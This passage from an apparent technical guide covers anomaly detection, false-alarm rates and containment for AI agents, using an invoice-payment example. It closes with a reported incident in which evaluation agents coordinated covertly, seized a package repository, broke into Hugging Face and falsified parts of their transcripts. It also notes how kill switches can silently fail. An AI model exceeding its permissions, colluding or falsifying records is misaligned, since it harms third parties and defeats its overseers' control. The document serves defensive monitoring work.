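The alternative is to replay a fixed set of test tasks and keep the old baseline if the results match. Chishti and colleagues propose this kind of check for updates to hosted models. A developer writes down the required behaviour, groups the tests by risk and blocks the update if any group misses its limit. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may violate the security rules. Each group has its own limit because a good average can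 hide a failure in one group. In their trial, login and database functions mostly stayed stable across models, while structured output changed more.

For the invoice agent, the company could prepare 60 test invoices, including credit notes, wrong quantities and planted instructions, with stored tool results so that every replay starts from the same data. It should run them twice on the old model version, while that is still available, to measure how much the old version disagrees with itself. It then runs them on the new version and applies limits such as these:

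| Behaviour | Condition for keeping the baseline |
|---|---|
| Payments without approval | none |
| Payments to accounts outside the supplier directory | none |
| Planted instructions that the agent follows | no more than with the old version |
| Invoices referred to a manager | the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within ±5 points |

The last condition follows a method Kaplan uses to report how large a drift a test could have missed when it finds none. Without this condition, a small and imprecise test would be the easiest to pass. Sixty invoices might well be too few to meet it. The other limits don't rule out rare failures. If none of the 60 invoices leads to a payment without approval, the true rate for similar invoices could still be almost 5%.

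Three runs of 60 invoices take little more than an hour, so most of the effort goes into writing the tests and keeping them up to date. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to decide whether a set of tests covers enough, where to set the limits or how many times to repeat each task. Their trial was small and manual, with three to five runs per task.

| | Suspend and rebuild | Replay and carry over |
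|---|---|---|
| Interruption | the agent stops after every known change | the agent can keep using the old version during the test |
| Recurring cost | up to 500 runs and 50 reviews per change, or weeks of real work | a few hundred runs at most, plus upkeep of the tests |
| Unannounced changes | missed, because nothing triggers the procedure | a scheduled replay can find them |
| Main risk | misuse during the new learning period | a change that affects none of the test tasks |

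Replay is probably the better default for the invoice company, with a rebuild if the results don't match. Even a rebuild can keep some of the old baseline. The list of payees and the usual amounts depend mainly on the company's suppliers, so the company can keep them when the model changes. The order of calls, the number of retries and the wording of arguments depend more on the model and may need new data. A new tool has no history, so the company has to build a baseline for it from scratch. For the first few weeks after any model change, the affected parts of the detector should only send alerts, as in the staged start.

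If an agent's behaviour changes and the configuration record shows no cause, the company should investigate before replacing the old baseline. The model may have changed without notice, but an attacker may instead have altered the agent's memory or a tool.

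## False alarms, missed attacks and the response to an alert

Once the invoice agent's baseline has passed its tests, the detector starts raising alarms about real payments, and someone has to decide how to respond to each one. Most of these alarms will be false even if the detector did well in tests, because attacks are rare.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and attackers hijack two of them. The detector flags 94% of the hijacked runs and 4.9% of the harmless ones. These detection rates are close to the headline results for Agent-Sentry, but the number of attacks is a guess. On an average day, the detector flags 2 × 0.94 = 1.88 hijacked runs and 9,998 × 0.049 ≈ 490 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 260 is true. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 41 hours a day, which is the work of about five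 full-time employees.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) set out this problem for computer security. The base rate is the share of all runs that are hijacked. If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is very small, the result depends mostly on f. The table keeps the detection rate at 94% and changes only the false-positive rate.

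| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 490 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 16% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 48% |

For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02%. A better detection rate would hardly help. If the detector caught every attack but still flagged 4.9% of harmless runs, only 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

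Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records. With a detection rate of 70% and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 58% of alarms would be true. With one per 1,000 harmless events, there would be 100 false alarms a day and at most about 2% of alarms would be true.

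He thought that even one false alarm for every true one might be too many for a lone security officer with other duties. No experiments had measured this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. They suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting the alarm by the time half its alarms were false.

The invoice agent completes only 20 runs a day, so the same rates would cause about one false alarm a day, which takes little time to check. But at two attacks per 10,000 runs, the company would face only about one attack a year. The reviewer would dismiss about 245 false alarms that year and might well dismiss the real alarm too.

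The detector also misses 6% of attacks, or about one every eight days at the large company. A run that causes no alarm is more than 99.99% likely to be harmless, but this figure is a poor measure of the detector because 99.98% of all runs are harmless.

### Reducing the number of false alarms

A published false-positive rate means little unless the company knows what the detector scores. If it scored each of the invoice agent's four calls separately, wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless calls and made its errors independently, 18% of harmless runs would cause at least one alarm. Axelsson acknowledges that his result depends on using ten records as the unit, since an intruder with a stolen identity may affect many more. An attack that makes one small payment in each of fifty runs would be easier to find if the detector scored the agent's whole day.

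The company can also choose to act only when two detectors both flag a run. If each detector has the rates above and their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 490 a day to 24 and the share of alarms that are true rises to about 7%, but the detection rate falls from 94% to 88%. Real detectors rarely make independent errors, though. For example, a new supplier with a backlog of invoices could trigger both a detector for unfamiliar payees and one for bursts of payments. AWS recommends collecting the findings of its security services in one place so that investigators can compare them.

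Erbacher (2022) revisits Axelsson's argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and calls for researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. The invoice company could do this by having reviewers record the cause of every false alarm. If a third of them came from month ends, a separate month-end baseline would remove more false alarms than a better detector would.

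### Unusual runs and harmful runs

Some false alarms will remain because rare legitimate work, such as paying the December insurance premium, is unusual each time it happens. Familiar actions, such as the monthly payments for paper that never arrives, can do harm without causing an alarm. An adversary who knows the baseline can also try to stay within it.

Silverlock also warns against revising an agent's permissions on the basis of its activity alone. A permission that nobody has used for months may exist for a rare recovery procedure, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. In his design, the log can support a proposed change, but a person has to approve it. A person should review an alarm in the same way, checking the payment against the same outside evidence used during the learning period.

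### Matching the response to the cost

The company can respond to an alarm in four ways. The table shows the drawbacks of each response if the alarm is false and its benefits if the alarm is true.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record it for later review | almost no cost | the action goes ahead | the agent reads more old invoices than usual |
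| Hold the call for approval | a few minutes of a manager's time and perhaps a late payment | no money moves unless the manager approves | the first payment to a new supplier |
| Narrow the run's permissions | an employee has to finish the invoice | the agent can do harm only with its remaining tools | a planted instruction appears in an invoice, so the gateway removes `schedule_payment` |
| Suspend the agent | all of the agent's work stops | the agent can do nothing further | fifty payments to an unknown payee in one afternoon |

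As a rough guide, a response is worthwhile when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × C, where q is the chance that the alarm is true, L is the loss that the response would prevent and C is the cost of responding to a false alarm. Suppose a single alarm has a 0.4% chance of being true, as in the example above. Holding a $1,900 payment prevents an expected loss of about $7 and costs about $5 of a manager's time, so it is barely worthwhile. Suspending the agent might prevent the loss of $95,000 in fifty payments, an expected saving of about $360, but it is not worthwhile if employees would need $400 worth of time to process the invoices by hand. If two independent signals raise the chance to 7%, the expected saving is about $6,500 and the company should suspend the agent.

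The company should have someone available to check payments that are due the same day, since these can't wait until the next morning. A reviewer can leave a payment due in three weeks until then without causing a problem.

Asking for approval works only if the approver reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, which suggests that approving can become a habit. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands and deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the kind of inattention that Silverlock predicts. Silverlock would reserve approval for setting up or changing a type of task and for a few high-risk actions. Each such approval covers a fixed resource for a limited time.

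Narrowing an agent's permissions doesn't require a reviewer, but it has to take effect before the agent can use those permissions again. In Silverlock's design, the gateway holds back a sensitive result until every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the new restrictions. The components also cancel older work and close or recheck open connections. The restrictions last until the task ends, and work that needs the removed permission has to start as a new task. Silverlock concedes that broad restrictions will also block harmless work.

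### Checks before a call and audits after a run

A check before each call can prevent harm, while an audit after the run can only detect it. But the audit can use the whole trace and evidence that arrives later, such as a delivery record. It can also take as long as necessary without delaying the run.

The check before a call has to decide quickly and with less information. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an automated check in which a classifier judges the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic warns that the check may let some risky actions through, block some harmless ones, and add a little cost and delay to tool calls. If the agent keeps trying blocked actions, the user eventually gets a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but it was testing its own product, and manual review is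 easy to match when the reviewer approves almost everything.

The better choice depends on when an action takes effect and whether anyone can undo it. An email goes out immediately, so it has to be checked first. But if the invoice agent schedules a payment on 12 June for 30 June, an audit that evening still leaves more than two weeks to cancel it. The company could check payments before they reach the bank if they are due within two days, and audit the rest each night. Attackers would probably ask for immediate payment, which is another reason to check urgent payments before they reach the bank.

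### Amazon's containment procedure

AWS recommends suspending an agent automatically when an anomaly exceeds a set level of severity, because an agent may otherwise continue for hours while it waits for a person to respond. The procedure has three steps:

1. Save the agent's memory, its active sessions and its pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a rule to its role that denies everything. The role itself remains, so investigators can still examine it.
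3. Notify the systems that depend on the agent, so that they switch to a fallback instead of failing.

Stopping the agent's process would not be enough, because someone, or an automatic scheduler, could restart it with the same identity and permissions. A sub-agent that already held a token could keep acting, as could an attacker who had copied the agent's credentials. Stopping the process first might also erase the memory investigators need to find out what misled the agent.

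The drawback of this order is that the agent keeps its credentials while the system saves its state. If saving takes 30 seconds and the agent makes a payment every two seconds, 15 more payments go out. The invoice company could avoid this by having the gateway hold all payments before the first step. The company also has to cancel any fraudulent payments already scheduled with the bank, since revoking the agent's credentials doesn't recall them. The saved list of pending operations would help it find them.

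For the third step, the company could fall back on queuing invoices for employees to process by hand. AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve the agent's return to service, and testing the whole procedure every quarter.

Automatic suspension is practical only with a high threshold. If every alarm suspended the invoice agent, a false-positive rate of 4.9% would stop it about once a day. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, instead describes a process in which a person reviews the alarm before any agent is suspended. The reviewer can undo a mistaken suspension within seconds. Waiting for review avoids needless interruptions, but it lets a compromised agent continue until someone looks at the alarm.

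### Blocking the same agent that the detector flagged

MuleSoft's gateway has a Rogue Agent Detection policy that flags suspicious behaviour and an Agent Kill Switch policy that blocks an agent once a reviewer has decided to suspend it. Each policy has a setting that selects which part of the caller's token to use as the agent's identity. According to the documentation, this setting must be the same in both policies.

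In the earlier token, for example, the invoice agent passed work to a payment agent on Dana's behalf. If the detection policy uses `claims.act.sub`, which selects the agent currently calling, it flags `payment-agent`. If a reviewer then suspends that agent, the result depends on the setting in the blocking policy.

| Setting in the blocking policy | Identity it finds in the token | Is the call blocked? |
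|---|---|---|
| `claims.act.sub` | `payment-agent` | yes |
| `claims.sub` | `dana` | no |
| `claims.act.act.sub` | `invoice-agent` | no |

The last two settings fail because the gateway requires an exact match with `payment-agent`. The reviewer would believe the agent had stopped while it continued to work. If an administrator noticed the failure and blocked `dana` instead, every agent working for Dana would lose access. A company should test the two policies together by flagging a harmless test agent, suspending it and checking that its next call fails.

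Even with matching settings, the suspension covers only the routes that have the blocking policy. MuleSoft applies this policy to model proxies, the programs through which an agent reaches its language model. Without the model, the agent can't choose new actions, but a script it has already started might keep running. The company should also revoke the agent's credentials for the bank and the accounting system, as in Amazon's procedure.

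### The Hugging Face incident: boundaries and alerts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were trying to solve their test tasks, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities.

Each run had its own container, and the agents had no direct connection to the internet. They got software packages from an internal repository, which was supposed to make direct access unnecessary. But many workloads shared one credential for that repository.

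OpenAI's monitoring also raised alerts, two of them before the break-in of 11 to 13 July.

| Date | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | a scan for reachable services inside the research network | responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | unusual activity after the package repository had failed | responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the repository, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials; hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
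| 19 July | unusual calls related to identities and permissions | responders stopped the evaluation and, on 20 July, found the connection to Hugging Face |

The first alert was a true alarm, and responders identified its source correctly. A more sensitive detector would not have changed their decision. In an evaluation of hacking skills, a network scan may have seemed less alarming than elsewhere. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or recognise its significance.

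Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) blames the response. The dates support this view, because the two weeks between the first alert and the break-in were enough time to stop an evaluation that OpenAI could have repeated later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

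OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts. The teams on call are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued. The rule suits evaluations because a needless pause does little harm compared with a break-in. It would be unworkable with 490 false alarms a day, so it depends on keeping severe alerts rare.

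Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a correlation among several signals revealed the attack. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the company ran an open model on its own servers, and it recommends having such a model ready before an incident. It has also improved its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

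### Whether the agents could have had a baseline

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each to work on a single task. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared repository, although OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

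These agents each existed for only one run, so they had no history from which to build individual baselines. The closest substitute would have been a pooled baseline from earlier runs of the same model on similar tasks, but that could easily have included the same misconduct. OpenAI dates the agents' first known file in the repository to 20 April and the first message to 12 May. It also found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved. Under a baseline learned in May or June, some of this behaviour could have counted as normal, and a moving baseline could have adapted to the increase.

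OpenAI could also have built a baseline for the repository, which served many agents and outlasted each of their runs. The 70,000 messages and files come to about 58 per agent over five days, a number that might seem normal in one long run even if the total was unusual. This baseline would have needed data from before 20 April or a careful review of later data. Because of the shared credential, it might have revealed unusual activity without identifying the agents responsible.

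The records may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, they found that agents had falsified small parts. OpenAI writes that no attempt at falsification it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately read. The two findings may concern different records.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and analysed the transcripts largely with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents in training, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the alerts and the agents' conduct in spring.

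A written statement of purpose would have been more useful here than a baseline. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, so any message between agents went against that intention, however often agents had exchanged messages before. OpenAI would still have needed a check to recognise messages in the repository, and someone with the authority to stop the evaluation when the check raised an alarm.
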